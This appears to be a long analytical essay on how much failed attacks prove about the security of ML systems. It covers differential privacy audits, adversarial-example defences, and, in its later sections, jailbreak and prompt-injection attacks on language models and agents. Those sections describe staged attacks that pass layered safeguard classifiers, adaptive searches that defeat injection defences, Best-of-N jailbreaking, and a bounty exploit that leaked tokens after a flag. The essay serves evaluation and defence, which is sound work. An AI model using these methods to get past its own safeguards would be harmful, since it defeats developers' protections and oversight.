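Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers with increasing powers. The weakest had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Those rates alone imply an epsilon of about 2.1, but because they came from only 1,000 trials, the attack demonstrated an epsilon of only 0.31 after allowing for chance.

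Attackers gained surprisingly little from seeing the model after every update, but they gained more when they could also change the inserted record at each step. On shopping data with a proven limit of 2, this raised the result from 0.25 to 0.37. The strongest attacker chose data that the untrained model already labelled perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so that the other records had almost no effect and the inserted update was easier to detect. The guarantee covers this setup, even though no sensible developer would train a model this way.

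The result of 3.6 leaves little room to lower the proven limit of 4 for attackers with all these powers. It doesn't show how much an attacker with only the finished model could learn. For that attacker, a low result might mean that the proven limit is too high or that the attack is weak.

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) identified the way auditors convert error rates into epsilon as another possible cause. In one of their examples, the true epsilon is 1 and an attack has a false positive rate of 23%. The general formula gives an epsilon of only 0.3, even though no attack with that false positive rate could do better. The formula would give the true value only at very low error rates, which take an enormous number of trials to measure.

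They solved this by using what they knew about the noise. DP-SGD adds noise that follows a bell curve, so the attack's scores with and without the canary form two overlapping bell curves. The auditor can estimate the distance between the curves from ordinary scores and then calculate how often rare scores occur. In a simple test case, this took 1,000 observations, compared with 100 million for the general formula. Each training step supplies observations, so two training runs were enough for an estimate close to the proven limit, even on ordinary datasets. The attacker still had to see every update. The method also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, which an auditor may need to check.

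Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number of training runs needed to one. Their auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the uncertain ones. Ignoring delta, each guess can be right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If 90 of 100 guesses are right, for example, epsilon is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. The method demonstrated a lower bound of 1.8 on epsilon where the proven upper bound was 4. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that, for some algorithms, the bound from one run seems to stay below the true value however large the audit is.

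The attacker's access also affects which bugs an audit can catch. If an attack demonstrates 0.46 on a correct program with a proven limit of 4, a bug would have to raise that figure almost ninefold before the audit could refute the claim. For an attack that demonstrates 3.6, a rise of just over a tenth would be enough. Nasr and colleagues found that their 2023 method exposed bugs that earlier audits would have missed. So for checking the code, an unrealistically powerful attacker is best, and its failure is the most informative.

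### Stricter counting

An auditor who tries many canaries and thresholds and reports only the best result can make a sound algorithm look flawed. Nasr and colleagues concede that choosing the threshold from the same observations that produce the bound is technically invalid, though common. Some newer audits avoid this. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* requires the auditor to make every choice before collecting fresh samples. *Canaries in the Bank* fixes its attacks in advance, and each attack uses five canaries with four error-rate bounds per canary.

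These precautions prevent false alarms, but they also make real violations harder to demonstrate. If an auditor divides a 5% chance of error equally among twenty bounds, each gets 0.25%. A perfect attack with 1,000 runs of each kind can then demonstrate an epsilon of about 5.1 instead of 5.8. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) likewise defines a violation as a lower bound above the claimed value at a stated confidence level. Under such a rule, some flawed algorithms will pass because the audit was too small.

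### Defences with no proof

Strong differential privacy often makes a model less accurate, so some developers use defences that have no proof but seem to stop known attacks. These defences have no proven upper bound on how much private information the model can leak, so the evidence for them depends mainly on how good the failed attacks were.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five such defences on CIFAR-10. They found that earlier evaluations had understated the leaks about tenfold, partly because they averaged over all records. In one experiment without any defence, they trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data and measured how exposed each image was. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of training images on average, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image.

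An average can hide this. In an extreme example from Aerni and colleagues, a "name and shame" algorithm only announces whether one particular person was in the data. That person has no privacy, but in a dataset of 50,000 people, the announcement can raise an attacker's overall true positive rate only 0.002 percentage points above the false positive rate. Adding more people makes the algorithm look even safer, although it still exposes that person.

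Overall accuracy is misleading too, because it doesn't show how confident an attacker can be about any one person. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data (the members). An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so a flagged person has only a 1.5% chance of being a member. An attack with rates of 10% and 0.1% flags ten members and about ten non-members, so a flagged person has about an even chance of being a member. The second attack is more dangerous, but on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members its accuracy is lower, 55% against 60%. The attack that exposed Backpropagation Clipping was right only about 52% of the time overall. Researchers now often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, for this reason.

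Training 20,000 models for every defence would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues used canaries that resemble the most exposed records. On the undefended model, 500 randomly chosen images would have given an attack success rate of about 4%, and even the 500 most exposed images gave 63%. But 500 images with random wrong labels came close to the worst case of 99.9% with only 64 models. A model has to memorise a wrong label to reproduce it, which makes the record easy to detect.

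The best canary depends on the defence. One of the five, SELENA, trains several teacher models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from their answers, using for each record only the teachers that never saw it. SELENA's designers had proved that the teachers' answers about a record reveal nothing about whether it was in the data, but the proof did not account for similar records. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate, teachers that saw the mislabelled image can pass on its wrong label when they answer questions about the near-duplicate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 13.8% of ordinary mislabelled images and 52.7% of those with near-duplicates.

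Another defence trains its final model only on synthetic images, and some earlier researchers had argued that it was private because those images looked different from the real ones. It seemed the most private of the five when Aerni and colleagues averaged over all records. With mislabelled canaries, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time, and the defence ranked second least private. A third defence, HAMP, scrambles the confidence scores that standard attacks rely on. The standard attack identified only 2.1% of training images, but one that used just the predicted labels identified almost three times as many.

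### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Developers who accept weak formal guarantees often argue that real attackers are much weaker than the one in the definition. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since the analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees every update, while most developers release only the finished model. Mathematicians assume this because they don't know how to calculate a tighter limit on privacy loss for neural networks in general. For some simpler models, they can analyse the finished model directly and prove a substantially stronger guarantee.

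The comparison by Aerni and colleagues also supports the reply. They tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and accepted an epsilon above 3,000, which gives no useful privacy guarantee. HAMP, the most private of the five unproved defences, leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD and was slightly less accurate. Another version of DP-SGD, with an epsilon above 100 million, also leaked far less than unproved defences of similar accuracy. A huge epsilon therefore doesn't mean that an attacker can easily identify people.

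But the evidence for privacy at such values is again that attacks failed. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack designed for DP-SGD that beats the standard one when the attacker sees only the finished model, but someone may invent one. When they pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer gave reasonable protection either.

Attack results for one model may not apply to another with the same epsilon. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Hu and colleagues showing that models with identical guarantees can leak very different amounts, depending on the training settings. Salem and colleagues prove that a model can resist ordinary membership inference without resisting the stronger attacker in the definition of differential privacy. They recommend choosing a privacy game that matches the threats a system actually faces.

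If attackers can only query a finished model, I think a careful audit with that access can be a better guide to the likely harm than a proof that gives an epsilon in the thousands. But in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, a malicious participant can have several of the powers that look unrealistic in other settings. A developer who relies on an audit therefore has to keep attackers' access as limited as it was in the test. If the developer later releases earlier versions of the model, the audit may no longer apply, but a proof that assumed access to every update still does.

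## Must the attacker know the defence and adapt to it?

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows everything about how a system works except the secret key. This assumption is called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military cryptography in 1883. Under it, a developer can't count on keeping a defence's workings secret to stop attackers from finding a way around it.

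In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They let a defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by using the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed set of secret numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. The design of the defence also fails because it is hard to replace, since that means building another defence.

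An adaptive attacker starts from the finished defence, works out why existing attacks fail against it and designs one that should get through. Many tests of AI systems use attackers who know much less. Some testers run a fixed list of attacks that worked on older systems. Others run a generic automated attack, which improves its attempts by trial and error but which nobody has adjusted to the defence. If the developer changes the defence after an adaptive attacker has failed, that failure becomes weak evidence that the property holds.

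If the attacker doesn't know the defence and adapt to it, a failure may not be evidence at all. Suppose a developer trains a filter on a public list of 500 attacks. The filter might block all 500 even if a reworded version of each would get through. The attacks would then fail against a flawed filter as reliably as against a sound one, so q1 would equal q0 and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

### Defences that disable the attack

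Research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, showed how misleading such failures can be. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The threat model usually limits the alteration, for instance by letting each pixel change by at most about 3% of the brightness range. An attacker with full access to the classifier can calculate the *gradient*, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, then recalculates the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times.

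*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full access. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they gave an attack no useful gradient to follow. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

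One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. A brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose a change. Raising it above 0.7 adds another 1, which can still change the label. The attack therefore misses adversarial examples that still exist.

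The designers knew that the ordinary attack wouldn't work and built their own. They combined the encoding with *adversarial training*, in which the classifier learns from attacks generated during training. They reported that the classifier labelled 80% of images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when classifying an image, but replaced its steps with a smooth slope when calculating the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had made the classifier less robust, because the classifier had trained against the designers' weak attack.

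Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers called it "computationally impossible" for an attack to cover many of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not push below their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training without hiding the gradient. Their designers had also claimed less than the designers of the other defences, and one claimed only 16% accuracy against an attacker whose changes were limited to half the usual 3%.

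### When designers attack their own defences

By 2020 nearly all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected 13 recent defences from leading conferences, before knowing which ones they could defeat, and got past all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own.

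Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking whether it suited theirs. One defence flagged an image if adding random noise shifted the classifier's scores unusually. Its designers adjusted their attack to allow for the noise, but the attack still made the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, which made the images easy to spot. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image of something else. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71% to zero, below the false-alarm rate on unaltered images.

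Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to make the gradient useless. The network passed on only the strongest signals in each layer, so tiny changes to an image made the output jump. Its designers claimed 50% accuracy under attack for their best version, but they had stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps and had not tried any that ignore the gradient and learn from the classifier's answers. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

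The 13 cases show that a defence that had survived its designers' adaptive attack was still very likely to be flawed. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a published defence, this matters more than how often designers' own attacks find flaws, which the cases can't establish. Designers who break their own defence usually don't publish it, so perhaps they catch most flawed defences and only those they miss reach a conference.

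### Signs that an attack is malfunctioning

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a faulty attack. Several follow from logic alone:

- **A larger budget should never hurt.** An attacker who may alter the image more can still make every smaller alteration. If success falls as the limit rises, the attack is faulty.
- **Full access should do at least as well as limited access.** An attacker who can see inside the classifier is free to ignore what they see. If attackers without the gradient do better, the gradient is probably misleading.
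- **An unlimited attack should always succeed.** With no limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even a limit of half the brightness range lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, which leaves the classifier guessing.

Testers can also double the number of steps. If this raises the success rate, the original attack stopped too early. They can also check the attack against random alterations, which should rarely fool the classifier on images where the gradient attack failed.

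Thermometer encoding had failed the second check in its designers' own results. The defended classifier's accuracy was 80% under their full-access attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different classifier, so the attack that used no access to the defended classifier was more successful.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five such signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide the gradient without showing those signs. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole checklist. A more direct method is to plant a flaw and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for 13 published defences in *Increasing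 Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* and found that the original attacks on 11 of them were too weak.

Attacks on language models can malfunction for more mundane reasons. Some try to force the model to begin its answer with particular words. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that mishandling an invisible space before those words could cut the measured success rate by 28%. On another model, the same attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on which reasonable settings the researcher chose. Neither problem produces an error message, so a tester could easily mistake a lower success rate for evidence of a safer model.

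### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language models worry about two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers on these problems had forgotten the lessons of image classifiers and gone back to testing defences with fixed lists of attacks and generic methods. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The defences included protective instructions added to the model's input, training on known attacks, separate filters, and tests meant to stay hidden from the attacker.

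For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. In one method, a language model wrote attacks and learned from how well they scored. In another, it repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The share of test cases in which an attack succeeded rose above 90% for most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, it rose from 2% with a fixed list of attacks to 96% with the chosen methods. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't explain the results.

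In a separate arm, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their attempts. As a group they beat every challenge, including a subset on which the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In nearly a third of the cases in that subset, therefore, the automated search failed even though a successful attack existed.

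Other studies have found the same pattern, though not always such a large effect. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences for AI agents and broke all of them with attacks designed for each one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made just three changes to an attack that the designers of a defence called Circuit Breakers had used to test it, and the modified attack succeeded every time.

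### A staged attack on a safeguard pipeline

AI companies often protect a model with several layers. One classifier screens requests, the model may refuse, and a second classifier screens its answers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline from openly available models. They set the classifiers to reject 15% of harmless requests, which would be too strict for most products.

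They then tried to get help with a set of clearly dangerous requests. The strongest generic attack they had used, which rewords each request in up to 40 ways, succeeded on none. Their staged attack, which found a way past each layer separately and then combined the results, succeeded on 71% with the same limit on rewordings. This was the best result among four versions of the staged attack.

The staged attack worked less well than the generic one on a model without classifiers. Testers who ranked attacks by their success on that model would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the pipeline.

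The attacker in this experiment could tell which layer had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues also built an attack using a stand-in pipeline based on a different model, then tried it on the original, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests. They call this an attack without access to the target, but to save time they chose the most promising candidates by trying them on the target's own components. A real outsider would have had to test them on the whole pipeline.

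### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

A developer might object that real attackers rarely have a research team or access to a system's code and internal calculations. If an attacker with these advantages defeats a defence, that doesn't show that an ordinary criminal would. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, but they accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

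But attackers can adapt without knowing the defence, as long as they can see whether their attempts work. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted instructions. An automated trial-and-error search, given no information about this method, succeeded in 76% of cases. Given full details of MELON, it succeeded in 95%, so keeping the design secret would have prevented only a fifth of the successful attacks.

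In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker even less information. The attacker didn't know whether the agent had a defence, or which one, and could only count its own successes. Someone who plants a request for payment in a public review and then checks their bank account would realistically be in this position. A filter called PIGuard stopped every attack on a fixed list, but the *AutoDojo* attacker succeeded against it in 28% of cases. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% with an attacker that could also see the filter's confidence scores. The two studies used different test conditions, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

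Attackers can also learn about a defence's design through ordinary use. McKenzie and colleagues note that the interface for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed users which layer had blocked a request, and that attackers could infer the same for OpenAI's GPT-5. They recommend hiding this information by making all refusals look alike. Such secrecy can slow attackers down, but a safety claim that depends on it holds only until the secret gets out, and the developer may not know when that happens.

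The strongest argument for testing with a well-informed attacker is that their failure covers more cases. If someone with full access and a properly working attack fails, people with less access would probably fail too, whereas an uninformed attacker's failure is little evidence that an informed one would fail. Carlini and colleagues add that such testing is useful even when nobody is attacking, because a deliberate search may find a rare system failure that random tests would almost certainly miss.

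Adaptive attacks are becoming easier to automate, so the effort they take is a weaker reason for skipping them. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate them. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that partly automated them for image classifiers. The AI agent in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 from real research code. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

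### What a non-adaptive test can support

A non-adaptive test can still refute a claim of safety, because if an old attack succeeds, no better attacker is needed to show the problem. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

If every attack on the list fails, the result supports a claim about attackers who use that list, or a very similar one, and don't adapt when they fail. This can be useful, because many people who misuse AI systems copy attacks they find online. The result can also show that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. The claim should name the list and its date, since the attacks in circulation change.

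*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, is a good example of how to report a failed adaptive attack. It tests the defence against fixed attacks and then against a published adaptive method. For most combinations of model and defence, the adaptive method never succeeded, so it had no basis for ranking its attempts. The paper states that a failed run of this kind "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claim to fixed attacks.

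That caution seems right, although it may slightly understate the evidence from the run. An attacker who can't get a first success has a harder job than one who can. But a method that suited these systems badly would also fail to get a first success, and nothing in the run shows which explanation is correct.

### Guarantees within a limit

*Certified robustness* means proving that no alteration below a certain size can change the classifier's answer for a given input. The designer relies on this proof instead of trying attacks, so there is no need to guess what an attacker knows.

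Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the only two labels. Its designers have proved that an alteration of size d can move each score by at most 2d. The label can change only if the two scores meet, which requires 0.8 − 2d ≤ 0.2 + 2d, or d ≥ 0.15. Any smaller alteration leaves the label unchanged, whether the attacker has read the code or changes pixels at random.

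As Carlini and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the images that someone has checked, and a much smaller alteration may fool the classifier on the next one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that randomised smoothing, a leading method, needs a lot of computing and typically certifies only alterations so small that larger ones can still go unnoticed. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it offers no such proof, makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and scales poorly to large models.

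Attackers can also make changes larger than the limit a certified defence covers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes adaptive attacks on certified defences, including the Shadow Attack. A correct certificate can't fail within its limit, but a larger change may be just as hard to see. For example, a faint change of colour across a whole picture adds up to a large total change.

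Limits on the size of an alteration work poorly for language models, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, and someone planting text in a web page can write whatever they like. For AI agents, it often makes more sense to limit what the agent can do. Progent, for example, restricts which actions an agent may take with its tools. Ma and colleagues found five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on one model. Only Progent also withstood their adaptive attacker.

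In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack written specifically against the defence Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one may just be a poor attack, and the paper calls its comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but there were no leaks in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it. The attacker built on its earlier attempts, so these attacks count as far fewer than 15,000 independent trials.

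Such rules have an advantage over filters because they don't have to recognise an attack. If an agent's software works correctly and lets it pay only the accounts its user has named, a planted instruction can't make it pay any other account, however persuasive the wording. But the user has to name the accounts. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users told the agent to do whatever a document asked, and a request like that gives the software no clear limit to enforce.

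## How large a budget must the attacker have?

An attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it may still fail because they ran out of money or time. To interpret the failure, we need to know how much of each they had and how much more a real attacker might have.

A budget has at least five parts: attempts, computing, time, money and expertise (which some official standards combine into a single rating). Attackers can often trade one part for another. They can buy computing, hire experts, and use AI in place of some expertise. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target. But some trades don't work. An attacker can't complete a task that takes ten hours of continuous work in ten one-hour attempts that each start from nothing.

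### Counting attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.9999^N, which is about 1% for 100 attempts, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would almost always report that the attack failed, although an attacker who could make 10,000 would probably succeed.

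The tester needs a larger budget than the real attacker. By the rule of three, n failed tries show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per try is below about 3/n. If the chance were 3/n, an attacker with n tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of success, the tester needs about 30,000 failed tries, or 300 times the attacker's budget.

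### Why real success curves flatten

Some requests are much easier to get past a model's safeguards than others. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance per try on half of the requests and a 1 in a million chance on the other half. With 1,000 tries at each request, the attacker succeeds on nearly all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or about 50% in total. If every request had the average chance of about 0.5% per try, the same number of tries would succeed on more than 99% of them.

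The total barely changes between 1,000 and 10,000 tries, but a million tries at each of the remaining requests would succeed on about 63% of them. A tester who stopped at 10,000 might wrongly conclude that they are safe.

This slows down an attacker who needs the answer to one particular request, but not one who would accept any harmful answer and picks a new request at random each time, because that attacker has a 0.5% chance on every try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the same two cases. It assumes that success rates vary smoothly across requests, following a Beta distribution. For an attacker who keeps trying the same request, the chance of still having failed after a large number N of tries is roughly proportional to N^−α, where a smaller α means that more of the requests are very hard. If α is 0.3,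 making ten times as many tries only halves the share of requests for which every try has failed.

A relationship of this form is called a *power law*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why power laws appear both when models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems and when attackers repeatedly attempt jailbreaks.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

If success grows predictably with the number of attempts, a tester may be able to forecast what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this with a very simple attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 harmful requests, randomly scrambled letters and changed capitals, and sent new versions until the model gave a harmful answer or they had made 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack succeeded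 on 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000.

They fitted the curve

−ln(success rate) = a × N^−b.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.89 at 100 tries and 0.25 at 10,000, so it roughly halves with each tenfold increase in tries. Extending the curve through these points gives a success rate of about 88% at 100,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues tested the method by using the first 1,000 tries to predict the result at 10,000, and their forecasts for text attacks were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

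Hughes and colleagues warn that some of the curves also levelled off in a way that wrongly suggests a limit to what the attack can do. The search on a request stopped when an automated judge reported a harmful answer. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though the attacker had not used all 10,000 tries.

The more recent *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to much faster growth when N is large, but *Escaping Alignment* finds that this faster growth could come from small sets of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attacker has enough tries to beat it, the success rate rises quickly to 100%. A larger set would probably include harder requests, so the success rate would rise slowly for longer.

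Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from tests that produced no harmful answers. A model that refuses a prompt may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer if someone sends the same prompt again. They calculate this chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. They then use the ten most dangerous prompts in the test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

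Their method assumes that −ln(p) falls as a power law in the number of prompts, where p is the chance that the worst prompt draws a harmful answer. Suppose −ln(p) is 16 for the worst of 100 prompts and 8 for the worst of 1,000. At 8, p is about 1 in 3,000, so a tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harm. If −ln(p) keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2 for the worst of 100,000, and that prompt will draw a harmful answer about 14% of the time.

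In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Such forecasts can reveal a danger that an ordinary test would miss, but they are much less reliable as proof that a system is safe.

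Both kinds of forecast assume that the larger attack will differ from the tested one only in size. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and consider only attackers who don't adapt. A new method can make the old curve irrelevant. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, they needed 274 tries to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 6,000 for their attack alone.

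A forecast can also fail because the test was too small to include any of the rare prompts that cause the worst harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulations of real use become imprecise when the harm is rare enough. It proposes generating prompts from random numbers with a known distribution, which gives rare prompts a defined probability, though that probability depends on how the tester chose to generate the prompts.

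### Two attempts to break Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what is allowed. It has tested them in a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025), and in a public challenge (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, web announcement, 2025). In both, the main goal was to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject.

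| | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000, mostly for partial successes | $55,000 to four winners |
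| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Demonstration system focused on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

Participants in the public challenge spent fewer hours and still succeeded, so a larger budget doesn't explain the difference. They were attacking a different system, and they learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. For most of the bounty, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try only once more. A filter is also much easier to secure if it can block 44% of all traffic. By the time of the challenge, Anthropic had developed a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than an unguarded model, although it is unclear from the announcement whether the public attacked that exact version.

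The two results are also less contradictory than they look. If we treat hours as independent trials, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak shows with 95% confidence only that people would find fewer than about one every 1,600 hours on average. The public found one in 3,700 hours, which is within that limit. If the bounty system had been that easy to break, the bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. Hours aren't really independent, since people build on what they learn, but the calculation shows that thousands of hours without a jailbreak can rule out little.

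The win condition matters too. Willison (2025), a software developer, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. In nine bounty reports, the answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to exploit the grading.

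They chose the stricter goal because they worried about non-experts, who would need correct help at nearly every step of a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. But an attacker who already knows how to do seven of the steps needs only three answers, and has a 22% chance of getting them. The attackers' failure in the bounty is therefore better evidence about novices than about people with some training.

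One bounty report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, which relied on a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more *tokens* (words or pieces of words) after the classifiers had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers, because they had correctly detected the harm. That is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers, but a claim about the whole system should count it, since a criminal could exploit a failure in any part.

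Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no grader, and that in normal use it could watch for suspicious accounts and update the filters. Each new version also needs its own test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that outside red-teamers and government institutes attacked again.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger competition against AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to break its rules in every category the competition tested.

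Most individual attempts failed. The organiser's summary (Gray Swan, 2025) reports that only 1.47% of chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, led to a violation. At that rate, someone who held 50 independent chats with it would have a 48% chance of seeing no violations, but participants together produced 1,613.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario raised this to close to 100% for most models.

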